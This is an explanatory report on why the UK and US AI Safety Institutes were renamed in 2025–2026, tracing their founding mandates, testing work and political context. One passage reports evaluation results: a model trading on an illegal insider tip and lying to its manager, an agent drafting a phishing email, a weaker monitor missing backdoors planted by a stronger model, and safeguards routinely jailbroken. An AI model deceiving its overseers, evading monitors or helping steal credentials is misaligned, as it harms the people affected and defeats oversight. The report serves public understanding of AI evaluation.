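# The 2025 Renaming of the UK and US AI Safety Institutes

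## What the two institutes are, and three explanations of their new names

The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the United States are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Both began as an "AI Safety Institute" and dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain went first, on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials. The UK government wrote in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that the new name would reflect a focus on risks "with security implications".

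The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under a plan announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It took its present name, CAISSI for short, in autumn 2026, after President Trump signed an order on 29 September requiring federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the order.

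Observers disagree about whether the institutes' work changed along with their names and, if it did, who benefits. Some critics think governments have handed safety work over to defence and industry. Others see the changes as ordinary effects of new governments and diplomacy. The British institute's leaders have maintained that it was doing security work all along.

### What a government AI institute does

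An institute of this kind is closer to a laboratory than to a regulator. The developer of a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability then available) agrees to let government scientists test it, often before the public can use it. Testing before public release is called pre-deployment evaluation. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can stop cooperating without breaking the law.

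The scientists then try to find out what the model could help a malicious user do, and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain detailed information about them. Developers therefore frequently give the US centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

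The results go to the developer, which can fix the weaknesses if it chooses, and to ministers or officials. The public may or may not see the results.

Neither body can block the release of a model. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Similarly, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the US centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

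A US president probably could not make the testing compulsory without a new law. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reviews the statutes a president might use. The most plausible is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require model testing, but President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. The relevant part of the act mostly covers gathering information, for example by inspecting a firm's books to find weak points in a supply chain, and Ball and Frazier think it is a poor fit for forcing firms to disclose an AI model. The framework for testing models' hacking abilities that the White House completed in August 2026 was also voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

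Other parts of government can stop a model. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the developer Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with export controls, after the Trump administration directed it to prevent foreign nationals from using them. The directive came from the Commerce Department, the US centre's parent department. The centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on what happened.

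British ministers have started to seek firmer powers. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, as Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed statutory access to models and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British regulation.

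### Four meanings behind two words

A good deal of the argument over the names comes from the fact that "safety" and "security" cover at least four different things.

Safety can mean preventing accidents, as it usually does when people talk about cars. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with US government researchers who crash cars with test dummies inside, publish the data and set national standards. The harm in such cases is unintended and comes from a product that fails. An AI equivalent would be a diagnostic tool that misses tumours, or a hiring system that marks down women. Bias fits this meaning of safety better than any other, and the UK government expressly put it outside AISI's focus when announcing the new name.

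People who work on advanced AI often use "safety" to mean something much larger, the prevention of catastrophe. Many of them worry most about loss of control, which is harm from an AI system that acts outside its operators' oversight. They study alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage if it doesn't). The British government kept this concern after the renaming, at least on paper. Ten days after the Munich speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the government had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people who misuse them.

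Security, as Kyle used the word in Munich, means protection against those malicious people, who might use a model to break into computer networks, commit fraud, produce images of child sexual abuse or build weapons. Engineers also use the word to mean protecting an AI system itself from tampering and theft, and the US centre has that job too.

Finally, officials tend to place the use of AI by armed forces under "national security". Here the state is the user, so the system must work reliably enough for military tasks and resist subversion by an enemy. A model could pass all of AISI's misuse tests and still be a bad choice for use in a headquarters or a weapon.

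Catastrophe and misuse overlap heavily, since a terrorist who releases an engineered virus causes a catastrophe by misusing a tool. But if an army relies on a model that then fails, the failure is an accident that requires no attacker. An institute that looks only for misuse would have no reason to test for such failures, and much of the criticism of the renamed institutes is about this gap.

One test can fall under several headings. For example, an institute that wants to know whether a model helps people make chemical weapons needs to measure uplift, meaning how much better someone does with the model than without it. A quick method is to give the model a fixed set of difficult chemistry questions and grade its answers. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published such a question set, or benchmark, for judging the risk of models in chemistry, which it had made in partnership with the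 US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A slower method is to give two groups of people the same harmless stand-in task, let only one group use the model, and compare their results. A month later, the US centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

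The institute can describe this testing as safety work because a chemical attack could kill many people, or as security work because the attacker would be a criminal or a hostile state. The questions, the grading and the report to the developer are the same either way. In February 2025 the British government put chemical and biological weapons first in its list of risks with security implications. In June the Commerce Department listed chemical weapons among the "demonstrable risks" for a centre that had neither "safety" nor "security" in its name. The results also interest armed forces. Kyle wrote that AISI works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess the "dual-use" scientific abilities of advanced AI, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. A list of an institute's tests therefore does not establish, by itself,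 which explanation of the new name is right.

### The three explanations

According to the co-option explanation, governments and companies have redirected the language and institutions of safety to serve military AI and the firms that sell it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, gave an early version in her statement on the British renaming. She took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. She welcomed the hint that AISI might examine the risks, but warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships, of the kind engineers apply to safety-critical systems. She and Sarah Myers West made the full case that April.

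The realignment explanation attributes the new names to political change. Britain had elected a Labour government in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Axios (2025) reported the British change alongside Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris the same week, which mocked "hand-wringing about safety", and the Trump administration's move away from safety as a primary goal. On this view, Britain picked a word that Washington could accept, and the American renaming was the kind of change a new administration makes to an office it inherits from its opponents.

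The continuity explanation is that the institutes worked on security risks from the beginning and the new names describe what they were already doing. Kyle said at the time that AISI's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the new US centre as a continuation of the old institute's core mission. Kyle and Hogarth had an obvious reason to reassure staff and partners, so their statements are weaker evidence than the institute's projects before and after the renaming.

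These explanations conflict only in their strong versions, such as "nothing changed" and "safety work became military work". Realignment is mainly an account of why the names changed when they did, continuity is a claim about whether the work changed, and co-option is a claim about whom the work serves. A new government could rename an institute to please an ally and leave its research alone, or it could also use the occasion to bring the institute closer to the army. A critic might accept continuity and add that the institutes served defence and industry from the start.

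### What would count for and against each

The topics that each institute kept or dropped are the easiest evidence to find. Continuity predicts roughly the same list before and after, so the loss of a topic central to the founding documents would count against it. Co-option predicts that the institutes would keep whatever is useful to defence buyers and drop whatever is inconvenient to them or to developers, especially reliability. Realignment predicts that they would drop the topics that the new government publicly dislikes. Bias is a poor test because all three explanations can account for its removal, though for continuity that depends on how much AISI had worked on it. Loss of control is more informative because work on it was unlikely to win favour with an administration tired of talk about safety, so an institute that continued it was probably following its own earlier priorities. The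 AI Security Institute still lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" in its mission, but the functions that the Commerce Department gave the US centre in June 2025 include nothing comparable.

The timing of the announcements gives weak support to realignment. The British announcement came days after the Paris summit, and the American one less than five months after the inauguration. However, a change of government is also when an industry or a defence ministry is most likely to get what it wants. Evidence that officials had settled on a new name before the elections would weaken the realignment explanation, and so would large changes in the institutes' work that did not follow a political event. The third American name is the clearest case of realignment, because the president evidently renamed the centre without changing its remit. The list of functions on NIST's *Center for Advancing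 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The co-option explanation predicts closer ties to defence bodies and developers. The press release announcing AISI's new name also included the partnership with the defence laboratory and a separate agreement between the government and Anthropic on the use of AI in public services. But a competent institute would need such ties too, because testing for chemical weapons requires people who understand them, and the developers own the models. The number of partnerships therefore doesn't show whether an institute has been captured. A better test is whether it still publishes results that its partners would rather not see. If it does, or if the ties turn out to be older than the new name, the co-option explanation is much weaker.

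The most distinctive prediction of the co-option explanation is that armed forces will come to accept AI systems on less evidence of reliability than they would ask of other critical equipment. In safety engineering terms, the risk threshold (the level of risk above which someone must act) would rise. Neither of the other explanations implies this, so a clear finding either way would be stronger evidence than any number of partnerships. It is also the hardest prediction to check. Neither institute's listed tasks include approving military systems, part of the American testing can take place in classified settings, and the US centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News, so little can be inferred from a lack of public evidence.

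The right explanation may well differ between the two countries, and continuity is initially more plausible for Britain than for the United States. Britain replaced "safety" with "security", which also suggests protection, while the United States chose "standards and innovation", which does not refer to any danger. The Commerce Department also told the US centre to guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

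## 2023 and 2024: what the institutes were set up to do

AISI changed its name twice and its purpose once before 2025. It started as an attempt to build up Britain's own AI industry, turned within months into a team that studied the dangers of AI, and became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The US centre was founded that same month under the name US AI Safety Institute.

### Britain's taskforce becomes an institute

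In March 2023 the UK government announced in a review of defence and foreign policy that it would set up a task force on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The task force was to advance Britain's "sovereign capability", roughly its ability to build and run such models itself, and the passage about it contained nothing about danger. In the review, the government treated AI as one of five technologies crucial to Britain's position in the world.

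A month later ministers gave the new Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, and the first pilots would start within six months. Ministers talked about safety largely as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public so that both would adopt AI.

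The emphasis changed in June, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce. Ministers announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that safety research would be a key focus in the months before the international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that November. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. To limit conflicts of interest, Hogarth agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

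On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security". Security was therefore part of the justification for a name change 17 months before Kyle's speech in Munich.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level every year for the rest of the decade, if the need continued.

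The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept some of the taskforce's work when it set up the institute. Under the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the department remained responsible for finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. AISI therefore never inherited the job of promoting AI, although the department expected safer models to lead to wider adoption. This counts somewhat against the idea that AISI served industry from the start, since ministers took the safety research out of a body that did serve industry.

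Later accounts tend to leave out this first phase. The Center for AI Safety wrote in *National Institutions for AI Safety* that the British body had been through a "bevy of names" but that its purpose, to deal with the risks of AI, "has always been the same". That is a fair description of the period after June 2023, but not of the three months before.

### National security officials and outside partners

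Hogarth recruited from the intelligence world and from AI safety research at the same time. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members of an advisory board, and three of them held national security posts:

- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security
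- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security

Two more were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who works on alignment. The others were a family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard, and an entrepreneur, Matt Clifford, who was helping the prime minister prepare the summit. The board later advised AISI.

The outside partners were a similar mixture. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, studied how frontier models might affect hacking. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised the renaming in 2025, led that work. ARC Evals, a non-profit since renamed METR, had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop "social evaluations". By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations and had also hired Rumman Chowdhury, an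 expert on the social harms of AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

In the founding paper, the department gave national security as a reason to have a government laboratory. It argued that only governments can test for national security risks because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. It promised that AISI would draw on the expertise of the "defence and national security community" for these tests. It also planned to take staff on secondment from the AI companies, whose models AISI would test.

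The head of GCHQ was on the board in September 2023, so the security services appear to have been involved before the renaming. There is less evidence that the armed forces were. The officials on the board were there to advise on the national security risks of frontier AI, which is different from helping an army adopt AI. Neither the founding paper nor the four progress reports of 2023 and 2024 mention the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the partner that worried Khlaaf in 2025.

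### AISI's four priorities

The founding paper has a list of four areas that AISI's early evaluations would probably cover:

1. Dual-use capabilities, meaning a model's ability to help malicious people with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, large-scale disinformation or getting hold of weapons.
2. Societal impacts, including psychological effects, invasions of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy.
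3. System safety and security, meaning how easily someone can break a model's safeguards or exploit poorly protected weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work).
4. Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself, adapt to attempts to stop it, or help to create more powerful systems.

The department also defined "AI safety" and "AI security", both of which were in scope. "AI safety" meant preventing any kind of harm from AI, "deliberate or accidental", including psychological, social and economic harm. "AI security" meant protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks.

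Under these definitions, testing whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent is safety work, not security work, because nobody is attacking the model. In 2025 Kyle classed the same kind of test as security. The claim that AISI had always worked on security is therefore plausible only if "security" has its 2025 meaning. The government of 2023 would have called most of that work safety.

### How AISI divided its effort

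None of these documents gives a budget or headcount for each area, so any estimate of how effort was divided is rough. On paper, societal impacts made up a quarter of the programme. It was still one of four areas in February 2024, when Hogarth (2024) described in *AI Safety Institute* what AISI would test.

However, both misuse and societal impacts had become narrower. Under misuse, AISI would now concentrate on chemical and biological capabilities and on hacking, which it thought could do significant harm on a large scale. Misuse no longer included disinformation, and persuasion had moved to the tests of autonomous systems. The description of societal impacts covered how interacting with AI affects people and what they use it for, and no longer mentioned bias or discrimination. AISI had also agreed with Chowdhury to find another way of working together, and Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist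 at Oxford, took charge of societal impacts.

The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) contains three case studies of early experiments, on misuse, bias and autonomous systems. They draw mostly on work done for the Bletchley summit.

To assess misuse, experts at Trail of Bits broke a cyber-attack into tasks and scored language models against human experts on each one. They concluded that the models of the time might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. This was a judgement by specialists, and nobody measured how well novices did without a model. AISI's own researchers found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. With the company Faculty AI, AISI also tried to get around models' safeguards. Basic prompting worked immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

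AISI designed a new test for bias. It made up profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities, and had a language model play the part of a friend who recommends a career. The researchers then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. For a teenager who liked French and History and had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomacy in 93% of cases and work as a historian in 4%. With less affluent parents, the same interests led it to recommend diplomacy in only 13% of cases and work as a historian in 74%. AISI chose career advice because a biased answer could plausibly affect how much someone earns. It also repeated an earlier study of image generators with newer models, and found that some requests for "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

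The material on autonomous systems came from outside partners. METR told an AI agent (a model that can plan and use tools) to steal a student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Apollo Research had a model manage investments for a fictional company and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. Redwood Research had a weaker model check a stronger model's code for deliberately planted vulnerabilities, and the weaker model missed them about half the time. AISI presented these results as demonstrations, and they don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

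AISI's founding paper mentioned bias, and three months after opening, the institute published an original experiment on it with numerical results. That experiment is evidence against the claim that AISI only ever did security work.

By May 2024, the balance had shifted away from societal impacts. In the UK AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth announced the results of AISI's April tests of publicly available models. The tests covered only cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, safeguards and autonomous systems. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, got past the models' safeguards. Looking ahead, Hogarth was particularly interested in whether AI agents could help malicious people with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons. Work on society continued through a new programme to make society more resilient to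 the risks of AI.

This narrowing happened under the Conservative government that had founded AISI, before Labour won the July 2024 election and while Joe Biden was still president, so a change of government can't explain it. AISI gave practical reasons, saying it had chosen risks that were "significant and plausible" and for which it had experts or could find partners that did. This is some evidence against realignment as an explanation for the work, though it has little bearing on the choice of name.

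### The US centre's first year

In the United States, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Besides the testing requirements for companies, the order gave NIST a series of tasks with deadlines running into January 2025. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, lists these tasks, which included guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), places to carry out tests, work with suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, methods for identifying AI-generated content, and a plan for international standards. NIST gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of areas where AI capabilities could cause harm.

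The Commerce Department created the US centre the following month to support these mandates, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The centre was based on a presidential policy and a department's decision, so the next administration could easily reshape it. A consortium of more than 280 organisations from industry, universities and civil society supported the centre, with working groups on generative AI risks, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security.

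The strategy that Commerce published in May 2024 had three goals, which were general enough to cover almost any topic. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists them as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practices, and supporting institutions and coordination.

Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's director, was more specific in June, in slides published with Tabassi's. The centre would build a new government capability to test frontier models directly, with an "initial focus on capabilities that could pose a threat to national security". It would also research interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and write guidance on safeguards and on detecting synthetic content. The slides about the centre do not mention bias. NIST had a project on inclusive hiring, but it was part of the agency's general framework for managing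 AI risks.

Kelly also argued that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to faster innovation. So innovation was part of the centre's justification for its work a year before the word was added to its name. In April 2024, NIST released a draft on synthetic content for public comment. In July, it issued draft guidance for developers on managing the risk that people would misuse powerful general-purpose models.

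### Access to models and joint testing

At the end of August 2024 the US centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, as described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The centre and the companies would also research together how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. As Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the agreements were not legally binding. The testing therefore depended on the developers' goodwill from the start.

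In April 2024 the British and US governments agreed to make their institutes' testing, standards and research compatible. The US institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart when giving the companies feedback on their models.

In November 2024 the two institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each ran its own tests and compared the model with earlier ones. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards, but not bias or other societal impacts, which AISI's tests in April had also left out. Both institutes found that they could routinely get around the safeguards they tested.

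### The October 2024 memorandum

The most detailed statement of the US centre's job came late in Biden's term. In October 2024 the White House issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, which assigned the following tasks to the centre:

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Act as the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after release | Continuing |
| Lead voluntary, unclassified safety testing before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy and other risks | Continuing |
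| Test at least two frontier models before release for capabilities that might threaten national security, if developers cooperate | 180 days |
| Issue guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities, addressing societal risks such as harassment and impersonation, preventing misuse, testing safeguards and managing risk from development to release | 180 days |
| Develop or recommend ways to measure models' abilities in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning | 180 days |
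| Work with the energy and homeland security departments on a plan for classified tests of chemical and biological threats | 210 days |
| Report to the president on test findings, on whether developers needed to reduce risks, and on how good the test methods were | 270 days, then at least yearly |
| Pass on the government's findings and recommendations to a developer whose model could significantly harm public safety | As needed |

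The centre had to test whether either of the first two models could aid hacking, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the creation of other models with such abilities. It would send its findings to the developer, the president's national security adviser and other agencies.

The Department of Energy led on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ, was to develop rapid classified tests of AI systems' hacking ability. Agencies that tested AI systems for safety had to share their results with the centre within 30 days.

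The memorandum also covered bias. It said the centre's voluntary testing should address risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, including discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, but only "as appropriate". The tests with a 180-day deadline did not cover any of these risks. The Biden administration had therefore allowed the centre to work on bias, and perhaps mildly instructed it to, while setting deadlines for work on weapons and hacking.

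The memorandum also explicitly exempted the centre from evaluating AI systems that the US government might itself use for national security. The agencies that wanted to use such systems had to evaluate them. An army considering a model for use in a headquarters would thus have been responsible for judging whether it was good enough, even under Biden, when the centre still had "safety" in its name. Critics of the renamed centre can reasonably complain about this arrangement, but the renaming did not create it, which matters a great deal for the co-option explanation.

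The memorandum's deadlines fell in the spring and summer of 2025, after Trump took office, so it is much better evidence of what the Biden administration wanted than of what the centre did.

The centre acted quickly on one part of the plan. On 20 November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. The initial members were the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The defence department's participants included its chief AI office and the National Security Agency. The energy department brought ten national laboratories, and homeland security brought its cybersecurity agency.

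The members would jointly develop tests and assess risks in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". NIST did not explain what the last of these would involve. It could mean testing for misuse, by checking whether a model helps an enemy plan an attack, or something closer to military evaluation.

The taskforce continued after the 2025 renaming and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The US centre's formal link to the defence establishment predates the renaming, as does the UK institute's link to GCHQ.

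### The founding topics compared

The table counts a topic as security if it fits Kyle's sense of the word or concerns the protection of AI systems from attack.

| Topic | Britain, 2023–24 | United States, 2023–24 | Security topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Founding priority; in the April 2024 tests | In the memorandum and the TRAINS Taskforce | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Founding priority; in the April 2024 tests | In the memorandum and the TRAINS Taskforce | Yes |
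| Nuclear and radiological threats | Not named separately | In the TRAINS Taskforce; Department of Energy leads | Yes |
| Safeguards and protection of models | Founding priority; in the April 2024 tests | Guidance required by the memorandum | Yes |
| Disinformation and synthetic content | On the founding list; no longer a focus of misuse testing by February 2024 | Guidance on detecting synthetic content | Partly |
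| Autonomy and loss of control | Founding priority; in the April 2024 tests | "System autonomy" in the memorandum | Partly: a model may cause harm without a malicious user |
| Bias and discrimination | Founding priority; original experiment published in February 2024 | In the memorandum, "as appropriate" | No |
| Psychological and other societal effects | Founding priority; absent from the April 2024 tests | Privacy and free expression in the memorandum, "as appropriate" | Mostly no |

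The first four rows largely support the case for continuity. Both institutes planned to test for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons long before they were renamed, and AISI had already run such tests. Hogarth's claim in 2025 that AISI had focused on security from the start accurately describes most of its testing by the spring of 2024, but it overstates the emphasis on security in the founding mandate, which gave societal impacts the same standing as misuse. When the government put bias outside AISI's focus in 2025, it cut something AISI had been set up to study and had studied, though that work had probably been shrinking for a year.

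The memorandum named autonomy alongside biological and chemical weapons and required tests of whether models could act maliciously on their own, but the functions that Commerce listed in June 2025 did not include loss of control. This was a bigger change to the American mandate than the removal of bias, which had only ever been a qualified part of it.

The early record is consistent with both continuity and the version of co-option in which the institutes served defence from the beginning, since either would explain why the director of GCHQ was on the board and the Pentagon was on the taskforce. Telling the two apart would require evidence of whether defence agencies later gained something the founding documents had not already given them, such as a say over which results AISI published, or a role for the US centre in approving military systems.

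## February 2025: the UK institute is renamed

In January 2025 ministers were still promoting AISI under its old name. On 13 January they published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Matt Clifford's plan for growth through AI. Clifford, an entrepreneur who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, listed global leadership on AI safety "via the AI Safety Institute" among the national strengths that made the plan's ambitions credible.

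Clifford's plan contained 50 recommendations, and ministers accepted them all, two with reservations. They noted that the plan focused less on safety than on productivity, growth and cheaper public services, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). In its response, the government promised to expand Britain's sovereign computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030.

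Ministers also still intended to give AISI a basis in law and to consult that spring on rules for the most powerful models, according to A&O Shearman's client briefing, *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The turn towards growth came two months after Trump won the election and a week before he took office.

### The Paris summit

World leaders met in Paris on 10 and 11 February for the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. Vance told them he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said the administration wanted American AI to remain the world's standard, opposed excessive regulation, would keep AI free from "ideological bias", and expected the technology to create jobs (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He warned foreign governments against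 "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and suggested that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules to protect their own position.

In a less quoted part of the speech, Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to work with allies to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from adversaries. He accepted security as a reason for allies to cooperate, even though he rejected safety as a reason for regulation. A European minister who wanted to keep working with Washington on dangerous models could easily have concluded that it was better to present the work as security.

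At the end of the summit, 58 countries, including China, France and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States did not sign. The Americans declined to give reasons, but the two governments seem to have refused "for contrary reasons", as the Law Gazette put it. A British spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

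Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with. The declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, partly supports the British complaint. It has passages on digital divides, energy use, jobs and the integrity of information, but none on national security, weapons or cyber-attacks. It also commends the Bletchley summit. The official reason is accurate but doesn't fully explain the refusal, because governments often sign declarations that leave something out, and Britain said it agreed with much of this one.

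When reporters asked whether Britain was following the United States in refusing to sign the declaration, a Downing Street spokesman said, "This isn't about the US" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025). He said the declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it would help Britain work closely with American partners. Five months later, Lord Effingham asked about the refusal in the House of Lords, and Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated the spokesman's explanation almost word for word.

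### What Kyle announced in Munich

Axios reported the new name on 13 February, and Kyle announced it the next day. He argued that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, so a government that wants growth has to deal with the risks. His examples were state-sponsored hackers who use AI to write malicious code and criminals who stole $25 million by imitating bank officials on a live video call. He also said AISI had found that models performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that it had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested.

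As Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, described it, the testing was "not a barrier to market access". Besides the name, he and his department announced several additions to AISI's work:

- a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on crime and security, including ways to stop abusers from making images of child sexual abuse with AI
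- work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on the dual-use scientific abilities of frontier models
- cooperation with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government-backed research partnership, and with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security
- an instruction to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer had released them openly

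Only the criminal misuse team was clearly new. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, whose director had sat on the taskforce's advisory board since 2023. The press release described the partnership with the defence laboratory in the future tense, but ten days later Kyle (2025) told the Commons science committee in the present tense that AISI's scientists "collaborate closely" with it. It seems more likely that this work was already under way when the partnership was announced than that it began in those ten days, though neither document gives a start date.

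Kyle added that the government could not publicly discuss the results of the tests on models from around the world and would share them with allies instead. This restriction could matter more than any of the new partnerships, because outsiders can judge AISI's independence only by what it publishes.

The government explained the change in a press release and a speech on 14 February, and then in Kyle's letter to the committee and a written statement to Parliament on 24 February. Differences between the four documents have contributed to the argument ever since.

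| | Press release | Munich speech | Letter to the committee | Written statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | AISI "will not focus on" it | AISI's scientists do not decide what counts as bias | AISI "will not focus on" it; other programmes in the department will | AISI's work "doesn't centre on" it; other programmes in the department deal with it |
| Loss of control | No mention | A research topic; losing control would be "catastrophic" | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | The same, and AISI will be "critical to this mission" |
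| Continuity | The work "won't change" | The name now fits what most people would expect | AISI "will continue" to work with partners in government | The name reflects priorities the team has "always focussed on" |
| Models from any country | No mention | AISI will test them and share results with allies | AISI will test them | AISI will test them and share research with allies |

The second row explains a mistake in the early coverage. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, published in *Fortune* on the evening of 13 February, Meyer (2025) wrote that AISI no longer appeared to be focusing on the chance that AI would run amok. Anyone who had read only the press release could reasonably have thought so, since all its examples involve criminals or hostile states. In Munich, however, Kyle said that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control,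 and that the world had to avoid losing control of advanced systems "at all costs".

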